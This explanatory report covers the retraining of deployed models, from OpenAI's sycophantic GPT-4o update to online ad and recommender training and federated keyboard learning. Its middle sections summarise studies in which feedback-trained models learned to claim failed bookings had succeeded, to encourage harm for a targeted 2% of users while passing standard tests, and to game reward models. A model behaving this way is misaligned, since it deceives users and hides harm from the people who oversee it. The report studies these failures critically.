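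OpenAI's automated tests and A/B results were good, but a few testers were uneasy about the model's tone. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the results overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, since vague complaints about tone must be common when a company changes a chatbot's personality. A sycophancy test would have given the complaint some weight, and OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

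### Periodic retraining

The case shows that OpenAI retrained a released model with user feedback and deployed the new weights under the same name. The evidence is strong because the company was explaining its own failure and had no obvious reason to invent the cause.

The April 2025 update doesn't prove that ChatGPT learns continuously, because OpenAI trained a candidate, tested it and released it as a finished version. When users complained that weekend, the weights didn't adapt. Staff noticed the problem, rewrote the model's instructions and put an older checkpoint back. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and the end of March 2025, or about one every two months, whereas Cursor's loop could release several checkpoints in a day.

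OpenAI also says that it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. However, Sam Altman posted on 25 April that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. The release notes for that day also mention "subtle changes to the way it responds". Attentive users could therefore know that something had changed, but they couldn't learn from either notice that thumbs ratings had become a reward, or that the model might agree with them more. Developers couldn't easily test the new version with a fixed set of questions either, because it was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API.

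### Experiments on training for approval

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither report describes the most direct test, repeating the training without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models. Researchers outside the company have run related experiments, with mixed results.

The study that most closely matches the incident predates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model talked to the users, a second language model supplied their ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, politics and advice on risky choices.

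Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user seemed to want encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to win over with harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change from the original model. The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable, but 2% of ChatGPT's weekly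 users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even at 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour and sometimes improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

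The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can do when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how often real users reward it.

 

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of human judgements in which people had picked the better of several replies. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points, compared with 10.6 in a collection from paid workers and 1.5 in one that sampled people across five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable replies was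 reasonable because the user was right.

When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while people in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's users are the most like ChatGPT's. But they see two replies side by side, whereas someone who rates a reply with a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT usually sees only that reply and can't compare it with a franker one.

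Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether training amplifies such a bias. They trained a small Llama model with rewards from an automated judge, which followed written criteria for qualities such as supportiveness. Some criteria rewarded agreement without mentioning sycophancy. After 10 training steps, models whose judge favoured these qualities agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models whose judge favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause the problem. Another 20 qualities, picked at random, gave effects in both directions.

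Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

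This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because OpenAI was explaining why the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one, and both had already gone through the earlier stages. But it does make the update's other changes harder to rule out as causes. OpenAI had also added fresher data, which could have contributed if some of it was used in supervised fine-tuning.

A model can also become more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Memory can also increase sycophancy without changing the weights. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average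 of 6.97 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder's summary went further, stating that memory strengthened the effect.

Meta has tried using feedback of this kind in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the model behind them, roughly one a month, each trained partly on conversations with earlier versions. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased how much people used the characters.

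The team found thumbs ratings and similar reactions too noisy to use as the main reward, and relied mainly on trained annotators. In the end, it used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep talking only to select training examples.

Of the eight released versions, only V12 failed. People who tried it used the characters 2.9% less intensively. Meta's reward model had scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. V12 also used far more emojis. It had learned to score well with the reward model, whose scores no longer matched people's preferences. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Its A/B test caught the fault because it measured usage, while the reward came mainly from annotators. Nie and colleagues don't report a measure of how often the versions agreed with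 users' mistakes, so the successful versions may or may not have been more sycophantic.

### OpenAI's promises and its record

In its second report, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations when it announced an update. This promise was voluntary and separate from any legal duty to report updates.

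OpenAI had documented earlier GPT-4o updates poorly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI dropped new GPT-4o, won't say what changed* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's account on X mentioned a new GPT-4o in August 2024, the week after it entered service. The release notes explained only that users tended to prefer it. In March 2025, Willison complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025) that the notes for a significant upgrade amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI's release notes now have a long entry for that date, however.

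The release notes up to August 2026 show a mixed record since the promise.

| Date of change | What changed | What OpenAI disclosed in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of June 2025 | New o4-mini snapshot | Nothing until 6 June, when OpenAI withdrew it |
| 7 June 2025 | ChatGPT's voice mode | A description and a list of known limitations |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Training to recognise distress, and the reason for it |
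| 10 January 2026 | Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | An explanation dated 4 February |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A short description of the new tone, no limitations |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | One sentence on tone and teaser phrases |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | A short description of style, no limitations |

The o4-mini update is the clearest breach. About a month after the promise, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot to adjust the length of answers, but the notes didn't mention it until the company rolled it back because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The thinking-time change of January 2026 didn't involve new weights, but users waited more than three weeks for an explanation of the cut, which was partly accidental.

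Otherwise OpenAI has generally listed its updates, including small ones, and it announced a new default model, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), in a separate post. It has been worse at keeping the part of its promise about limitations. The short notes of 2026 describe what OpenAI hoped to improve and leave out what might get worse, much like the note of 25 April 2025. Most also don't state whether the weights changed. "Improves follow-up tone" could describe new training or a new system prompt, and only a few entries make clear which it was.

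We can't tell from the notes how many updates OpenAI left out. The o4-mini snapshot appears there only because it went wrong, and there would be no record of an unlisted update that caused no trouble. In autumn 2026, OpenAI instead gave advance notice in its developer changelog that one model's underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". Customers who read this know to expect new weights under the same name, but not when.

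## Recommendation and advertising systems that never stop training

Advertising companies have routinely updated the weights of deployed models for more than a decade. The models that choose which ads and videos people see train on clicks and viewing times as these come in, and operators copy the new weights to the machines that serve users, sometimes every minute. Engineers at several of these companies have published their methods, so there is little doubt that a deployed model can train continuously. It is less clear how much of the method would work for a language model.

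### How one click changes the weights

When someone searches on Google, an auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price. The auction depends partly on how likely the person is to click on each ad. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that Google used to estimate this likelihood. The model had billions of weights and made many billions of predictions a day, but it was much simpler than a language model because it had only one layer.

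Each weight belongs to a feature, which is one fact about the situation, such as a word in the ad or the country it comes from. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of -2.2 gives about 10%.

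Google then shows the ad and records the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. In its simplest form, the update to each weight is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p-y)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose the model predicted a chance of 0.10, the user clicked, and the learning rate is 0.05. Then $p - y$ is -0.90, and the weight of every feature present rises by 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Had the user not clicked, each of those weights would have fallen by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A click therefore moves a weight nine times as far as a missing click. If one person in ten clicks, nine small falls cancel one rise and the weight stays roughly where it was. If people start clicking more often, it drifts upwards.

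A single update that raises the weight of each present feature by 0.045 moves the estimated chance from 10% to about 10.4% if one feature is present, and to about 14.8% if ten are. The weights of absent features don't change, because their $x_i$ is zero. An ad request typically involves only hundreds of features out of billions, so each click changes a tiny part of the model.

Google's production version gave each weight its own learning rate, which shrank as evidence about that feature accumulated. A common word's weight moves very little, while a new ad's weight can change quickly. The team measured the benefit with AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Separate learning rates cut the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 11.2%, and the team regarded a 1% cut as large.

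Continuous training also let Google test the model continuously. The model made a prediction for each ad view before training on the outcome, so every view served first as test data and then as training data. Google totalled the errors hourly and broke them down by country and topic, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

Facebook used a related method for its ads, which by 2014 reached more than 750 million people a day. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3%. Fresher training data also helped, but much less than choosing the right inputs and kind of model.

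Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) explains that the company, now called X, trained its ad models continuously because new ads, new users and changing audiences quickly made them out of date. But some people respond to an ad only after a delay. If 10 of 100 viewers will eventually click but only 4 do so in the first minute, a system that trains after one minute learns a click rate of 4%, while a system that waits an hour learns the correct rate of 10%, but from older data. Twitter's account covers only ads, so it doesn't show whether X retrains the model that ranks people's posts in the same way.

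### Sending only the weights that changed

Google had to copy its 2013 model to many data centres, and copying became harder as models grew. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a solution from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, whose recommendation models are usually several terabytes.

Most of that size is in embedding tables. An embedding is a row of numbers that represents one user, video or ad, and these numbers are trained like any other weights. Engineers call the tables sparse because each example uses only a few rows. A much smaller neural network, whose weights they call dense, combines those rows into a prediction.

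ByteDance trains a model on stored data, puts it into service, and then continues training it on live data. One queue records what users do, and another records the features behind each recommendation. A program matches records from the two queues that belong to the same request to make training examples. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, so the program keeps older features on disk until the action arrives. Training machines use the examples to update their copy of the weights, while other machines hold the copy that serves users.

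Copying several terabytes takes a while, and the serving machines would need twice the memory to receive a whole new model while still using the old one. Monolith therefore keeps a list of the rows that have changed since the last copy and sends only those, at intervals of minutes. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 rows change in a minute. If each row holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes, or one part in 5,000 of a two-terabyte model. The dense weights change more slowly, so ByteDance sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

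As a result, the model in service doesn't match any single checkpoint. Some of its rows may be a minute old while the network that uses them is nearly a day old. Liu and colleagues noticed no obvious loss of quality from the mismatch. But identifying the exact model that made a past recommendation would require a record of when each part had last changed.

To measure how much delayed updates hurt predictions, the researchers used a public dataset of ad clicks covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in 10, 50 or 100 pieces, which correspond to updates about every five hours, every hour and every half hour. The model made predictions for each piece before training on it. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a model that stopped learning after day five.

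| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours added 0.24 points, and updating every half hour added 0.37. Most of the extra benefit came from shortening the interval from five hours to one, and shortening it further to half an hour gained only 0.02 points. These differences are small, but a large advertising business can profit from them.

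A seven-day live A/B test on one of ByteDance's ad models found a much larger gain from continuous training, with AUC 14.0% to 18.1% higher each day. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the percentage or how old the comparison model's data was. If it was very old, the test shows the harm of leaving a model without updates more than the benefit of updating it every minute. The replay experiment is a better guide to choosing between update intervals of hours and minutes.

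### Recommenders built like language models

Since 2024, some companies have applied continuous training to models that more closely resemble language models. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app has about 400 million daily users, has been the most active in publishing its methods. Its *KuaiFormer* (2024) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to pick candidate videos. The model trains on live data, and the serving system receives new weights every few minutes or less.

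Kuaishou next built a model that generates recommendations the way a language model generates text. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model represents each video with three tokens. The model takes a user's viewing history and generates the three tokens of a video to show next. Kuaishou built versions with 15 million to 2.6 billion weights.

After its initial training, OneRec trains on a live stream of user activity in two ways at once. First, it learns to predict the videos in the half of viewing sessions with the longest play time. Second, it uses reinforcement learning. The model generates 512 candidate videos for each of a random 1% of the users in that data. A separate reward model, trained to predict reactions such as likes and long views, scores the candidates, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

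The reinforcement learning caused a fault much like Composer's broken tool calls, in which more than half of the token combinations that OneRec generated matched no real video. The training had lowered the probability of low-scoring videos so much that some valid combinations became about as unlikely as meaningless ones. Kuaishou fixed this by adding a reward for valid combinations, which raised the share of valid outputs to 95%.

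Every 1,000 training steps, Kuaishou sends OneRec's new weights to the service that generates the 512 practice candidates. This is a schedule for training, and it doesn't show how often viewers get a new model. Later work is more direct on that point:

- *OneLoc* (2025), Kuaishou's recommender for local shops and services, trains on a stream of user logs and periodically updates the model that serves users.
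- Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, describe an ad model with 160 million weights. It trains continually, and Kuaishou pushes the new weights to its servers in real time. The company has fully deployed it and reports up to 4.2% more ad revenue than from its older system.
- *TAGR* (2026) covers ads in Kuaishou's live streams, where the training system also sends new weights to the servers periodically.
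- Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, report that the Russian company Yandex updated a music recommender every ten minutes during an A/B test, although each update took tens of minutes to complete. One model replaced a chain of more than 15 separate candidate generators and the rankers after them, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

Frequent updates can slow a service down. *RecoGEM* (2026), a system for serving generative recommenders, originally rebuilt its whole serving program for each update and pushed it to machines that were still answering requests. The slowest 1% of requests then took two to three times as long. Its engineers now prepare and check the new version separately and switch traffic to it only when it is ready. The service has since kept 99% of requests under 80 milliseconds at up to 60,000 requests a second.

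### Learning from its own choices

A recommender learns only from what it has shown people, so its choices shape its training data. Suppose two videos would each be liked by 10% of viewers. The system shows each to 20 people, and by chance the first gets three likes and the second gets one. The model estimates 15% for the first and 5% for the second. If it always picks the video with the higher estimate, it shows only the first from then on. The first video's estimate falls towards 10% but stays above 5%, so nobody sees the second video again and its estimate stays at 5%. Based on the logs, the system then seems to have chosen the better video, although viewers would like both equally.

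The usual remedy is to show some items on which the model has little data. McMahan and colleagues accept that an ad system must sometimes do this, while still mostly showing ads that are predicted to do well. Google also corrected its predictions so that ads with a predicted 10% chance of a click got clicks about 10% of the time. Because those predictions influence which ads people see next, the team could not guarantee the correction's effect in theory without strong extra assumptions.

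Kuaishou ran into the same limit with OneRec. Its initial training used videos that the older recommender had shown, so the model could at best imitate that system. Reinforcement learning lets it try other videos, but the result then depends on the reward model's scores.

Kuaishou compared a version of OneRec that learned from the candidates it was currently generating with one that learned from candidates generated by the fixed, pre-trained model. The reward was the predicted chance that people would watch a video. The version that learned from its own candidates scored 5.6% higher on this prediction, but it increased time spent in the app by only 1.56% over Kuaishou's older system, compared with 1.51% for the other version. Kuaishou blamed a poorly chosen reward and "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise the predicted score without a matching change in what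 viewers did.

Without extra filters, OneRec also showed many more clips from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-cut other people's videos. Kuaishou reduced the reward for these clips once their share passed a limit, which cut their exposure by 9.59% without noticeably changing viewing time.

Neither result isolates the feedback loop. Viral clips may have scored well from the start, without the model reinforcing its own choices. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to keep one group of users on a model trained partly on randomly chosen videos and compare them with other users over months. Kuaishou's published test of OneRec lasted one week, long enough to measure viewing time but too short for most changes in people's taste.

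### What an outside auditor could learn

The companies reported all the update intervals above, and an outsider would struggle to check them. An auditor can open accounts, behave in a fixed way and record what the feed shows. But a feed that reacts within seconds to the last video someone watched is not evidence of retraining. OneRec takes as input a user's 20 most recent interactions and a compressed version of up to 100,000 older ones. Its recommendations would therefore respond to the user's behaviour even if its weights never changed, just as a chatbot's replies respond to the conversation.

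To detect new weights, the auditor would need to submit the same viewing history twice and get different results. Ordinary accounts don't allow this, because every visit adds to the history. The catalogue also changes as people upload new videos. Someone inside the company could replay a stored request against two sets of weights. An outside auditor could show that the feed had changed for a group of accounts, and perhaps that it favoured certain content, but would find it very hard to tell whether retraining was the cause.

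### How far the precedent reaches

Language-model companies can copy many of these methods. They already log what users do, and Cursor has shown that a company can use such logs to produce new weights within hours. RecoGEM's method of preparing a version separately and then switching traffic to it doesn't depend on what the model is for.

An A/B test gives less assurance about a model that keeps training. Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of its traffic for a week before expanding it to about 25% of requests. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that each change to Kuaishou's ad system, which also learns continuously, was likewise tested on 5% of traffic for seven days. If the weights change every minute, a seven-day test covers about 10,000 successive versions. A good result then supports the design and the training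 method, but the weights released the next day have not been tested in this way. An advertising company can accept this, since a bad update usually means less relevant ads for a while, and hourly error figures should soon reveal it. A week's average would give little reassurance about a chatbot that people ask about medicines.

Monolith's partial updates are even harder to copy in a language model. They work because a click on one video changes that video's row and leaves most others unchanged. A language model has no separate row for each fact or user. Almost any conversation passes through most of its network, so training on one can change weights that affect unrelated answers. Composer's loop updates all the model's weights, and the open model it is built on has about 6,500 times as many as Kuaishou's 160-million-weight ad model. Generative recommenders may also be losing the option of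 partial updates. Kuaishou found that its largest OneRec model did as well when it represented past videos by their tokens instead of by rows in a huge table. Without the table, there are far fewer separate rows to send.

Recommenders also need frequent updates more than language models do. Liu and colleagues argue that a user's interests can shift within a minute, whereas visual and linguistic patterns barely change over centuries. That overstates how stable language is, since programmers adopt new tools every month. But a language model can often get new information from a search or a document without new weights, so a delay of a few weeks hurts its performance less than it hurts an ad system's.

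An ad model also only has to produce a probability between 0 and 1. Engineers can compare that probability with what people did and quickly see whether an update made the model worse. OneRec's output is almost as restricted, consisting of three tokens that must point to an existing video. A chatbot uses the same weights to write code, discuss a divorce and refuse a dangerous request, and a better score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

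The clearest advantage ad systems have over language models is their training label, the click. It usually arrives within minutes and always means the same thing, although it doesn't prove that the ad was good for the person who clicked. Among language models, Cursor's Tab comes closest to having such a label, because programmers accept or reject its suggestions within seconds. Chatbot feedback is harder to interpret, because someone who closes the chat after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

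## Phone keyboards that train on the device

A phone keyboard guesses the next word, and the word its owner then types is a training label almost as clear as an ad click. Google has used those words to train the small language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, which had over a billion installs by 2019. Typed text is far more private than clicks, so Google and Apple have developed ways to learn from it without reading it.

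### How a phone takes part

In 2016, Google introduced federated learning, in which devices compute updates on their own data and send only those updates to a server. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked for Gboard's next-word suggestions.

1. Gboard keeps some of the text its owner types in a store on the phone.
2. The phone qualifies for training when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, which usually means Wi-Fi.
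3. The server sends a training copy of the model to a group of qualifying phones.
4. Each phone trains that copy on its own text, about 400 sentences on average, and sends back the result.
5. Once 100 to 500 phones have replied, the server averages their updates, discards the individual ones and starts another round from the new average.
6. After several thousand rounds, Google tests the finished model and ships it to phones.

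The average gives more influence to phones with more text. If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples, $N$ is the total number of examples and $\Delta_k$ is the change phone $k$ made to a weight, the combined change is

$$\Delta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k.$$

Suppose three phones have 100, 300 and 100 examples, and their training changes one weight by +0.02, -0.01 and +0.04. Weighting each change by the phone's share of the examples gives a combined change of 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.6 × (-0.01) + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.004 - 0.006 + 0.008 = +0.006. A plain average would be higher, about +0.017, because it would give the phone with the negative change one third of the weight, although it had 60% of the examples.

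A phone that trains overnight works on a candidate model, while its keyboard keeps using the model Google last released. The weights that serve users change only when Google ships a new file, so on the scale of changes described earlier, Gboard is closer to periodic new versions than to Cursor's continuous loop.

Hard and colleagues' model had 1.4 million weights. Training took four to five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. In a live test, the model's top suggestion matched what the user typed 5.82% of the time, compared with 5.24% for the older system, based on counts of word sequences. When the same network was trained on Google's servers, using 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets, it reached 5.76%. Users tapped only about 2.4% of the suggestions, so most of the training text was in their own words, and the released model had little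 influence on what its successor learned.

A keyboard can also learn a user's surname without retraining its main model. In 2018, Gboard supplemented its main word-count model with small personal models built from the user's typing history, contacts and email. Google has also tried giving each phone its own neural weights. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) trained the shared model further on each phone's text and found that a significant fraction of users benefited. This was an evaluation and doesn't establish that Google launched the feature. Adapters for individual users of large language models serve the same purpose.

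### What differential privacy promises

The model update a phone sends back can reveal what the person typed, even though the text itself stays on the phone. A next-word model scores every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the scores of words the person typed and lowers the others. Anyone who has both the model the phone received and the model it sent back can look for the words whose scores rose. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from Gboard's next-word model with high accuracy, and the word order well enough to reconstruct sentences, even with noise added on the phone.

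One defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many updates. If one phone adds a secret number to its update and another subtracts the same number, neither update is readable alone but the total is correct. The finished model could still have memorised someone's unusual sentence, a risk that differential privacy is meant to reduce.

A training method $M$ is differentially private if its result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Formally, take two sets of phones, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one phone's data. For every set $S$ of possible results,

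$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google provides this protection in two steps, described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each phone's update is first shrunk if it exceeds a size limit, and the server then adds random noise with a standard deviation seven times that limit. The noise hides any one phone's contribution but not the trend shared by the 6,500 or more phones in each round.

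Xu and colleagues report privacy mainly as zCDP, or $\rho$, where smaller values also mean stronger privacy. Across their more than twenty models, $\rho$ is between 0.2 and 2. For a Russian model with $\rho = 0.32$, the equivalent $\varepsilon$ is 5.13 at a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. Since $e^{5.13}$ is about 170, some results could be 170 times as likely with a given phone's data as without it, which sounds like hardly any protection.

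That is a worst case, and the number is easier to understand when converted into an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether your phone's data was included. Suppose the attacker sees everything the training releases and knows every other phone's data. Random guessing would be right half the time. With normally distributed noise like Gboard's, the attacker's best possible success rate is about $\Phi(\sqrt{\rho/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

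| Model or release | $\rho$ | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard, US English, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 64% |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Portugal | 1.86 | 83% |
| US Census Bureau, as cited by Xu and colleagues | over 2.6 | over 87% |

The privacy guarantee is weaker for Portugal because it has fewer phones. Google estimated about 830,000 there, against 15 million for US English, so each phone had to take part in training more often. The guarantee covers a device, so someone who types on two phones gets less protection. It also doesn't count the privacy lost in a modest amount of tuning before the final run, and it depends on the server running the training protocol correctly.

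This kind of privacy protection weakens each time a company trains on the same people's data, because the values of $\rho$ add up. A company that retrained every month at $\rho = 0.25$ would reach 3 after a year, and the attacker's best success rate would rise from 64% to about 89%. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's would quickly use up any reasonable privacy budget unless each run used different people's data.

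The noise did little harm to Gboard's accuracy. In Germany, the private neural model's predictions were 12.49% more accurate than those of the word-count model it replaced. For US English, where the previous model was already a neural network but had no formal privacy guarantee, accuracy rose by 0.11% and users picked suggestions 0.39% less often. Google then required differential privacy for all future launches of Gboard's neural language models. By July 2025 it had replaced the older models too, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

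### Google moves the training to its own servers

The later use of synthetic data has made "trains on the device" a less accurate description of Gboard. Xu and Zhang describe having a large language model write imitation phone chats, then training small keyboard models on them before any private training begins. This improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% compared with starting from web text. Private training on real typing still improved the models significantly, and Google considers it critical before a launch.

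Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, and training one on phones would strain the federated system. Google instead trains a small model privately on users' text and uses its scores to judge which synthetic examples resemble real typing. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) also describes a reweighting model that learns to predict the results of live A/B tests of deployed models. The examples it favours count for more in further training. People's responses to one version therefore affect the weights of a later one, although the large model never trains on their text.

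The other development is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read, and which can prove to a phone what program it is running. Google first used it in Gboard to find new words, across more than 900 languages according to InfoQ (2025). This counts words and doesn't itself change any weights.

By September 2026 Google was also using encrypted uploads from phones for training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload the training data itself instead of computing updates. Before uploading, a phone checks that Google has published the permitted training program in a public log. The system releases the decryption keys only to hardware running that program, and the keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days.

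With all the data in one place, the server can spread participation evenly across phones. An English model trained for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, which meant using 11.8 million uploads a total of 32.5 million times, so the server didn't need to use any phone more than three times. Under the old system, it could have used one phone up to eight times in the same number of rounds. With fewer repeats, the same privacy requires less noise.

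The phones also do much less work in the new system. In a 38-day run of the old system for Japanese, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point contributed, partly because phones kept dropping out before finishing. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Google then tested an English model trained this way, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Its $\rho$ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production. The lower value reduces the attacker's best success rate from 71% to 63%. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same. Shorter training would allow more frequent releases, but Daly and colleagues don't report a release schedule, and neither do the Gboard papers of 2018 and 2023.

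The drawback is that the text now leaves the phone. Google can't read it if the hardware works as intended, but Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current processors have known security limits. On its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Google describes the older method, in which federated learning sends what it learns but not what users type. Google's researchers redefined federated learning in 2024 in terms of users' control over their data, so training no longer has to happen on the phone to count as federated learning.

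### Apple's tuning, training and polling

Apple built its system for a different purpose. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, began with speech recognition, where each phone builds a personal vocabulary from sources such as contacts and frequently visited places. About 30 shared settings control how the phone builds this vocabulary. In federated tuning, phones try different settings on stored examples and report how well each worked. Apple's server then narrows the range and sends out another set to try.

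For news recommendations, one of the tuned settings was how quickly an article's personalised score fades with time. Tuning six settings over six iterations raised the number of articles people viewed per day by 1.98%. A second run, with 11 settings, raised it by 1.87% and time in the app by 0.90%. For spoken requests where the personal vocabulary changed the transcript, it lowered the word error rate from 24.4% to 20.1%. The server learns a handful of numbers, the personal vocabulary stays on the phone, and no neural network is retrained.

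Apple later added federated learning to the same system, and Paulik and colleagues list the predictive keyboard and error correction among its uses. Federated learning does change the model's weights. Phones train on local data, add noise and send encrypted updates, and Apple's servers average them and add more noise. Paulik and colleagues give no figures for the keyboard, so their account doesn't show how much it improved or how often it changed. They say Apple commonly runs A/B tests before fully deploying such models.

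*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a third approach, which Apple uses for its generative features. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji, Apple polls phones on whether a particular phrase has appeared on them, and each phone sometimes sends a random answer. Suppose 100,000 phones each send the true answer half the time and otherwise send yes or no at random with equal probability. If the phrase has appeared on 2% of the phones, about 26% will send yes. Subtracting the 25% expected from random answers and doubling the remainder gives 2%. But chance would typically shift this estimate by about 0.28 percentage points, or 280 phones, so a phrase that appeared on only ten phones would be undetectable. Apple says its own noise level hides any term until hundreds of people use it.

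For email summaries, Apple writes synthetic messages and sends numerical descriptions of them to phones. Each phone compares these with a few recent emails, then reports which description is closest, again with noise added. Apple can then produce more messages like the ones reported most often and use them for training or testing. Apple says it doesn't use people's private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the large models behind these features. This process alone changes no weights. If Apple trains on the synthetic messages, the weights change on its servers, and users receive the new weights only in a later version.

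| System | What leaves the phone | Do neural weights change? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, federated learning | Model updates | Yes, at the next release | Phones train, Google averages |
| Gboard, secure hardware | Encrypted text | Yes, at the next release | Google's servers |
| Gboard proofreading | Training signals for a small helper model | Yes, in a later version | Google's servers |
| Apple keyboard, federated learning | Noisy, encrypted updates | Yes, at the next release | Phones train, Apple averages |
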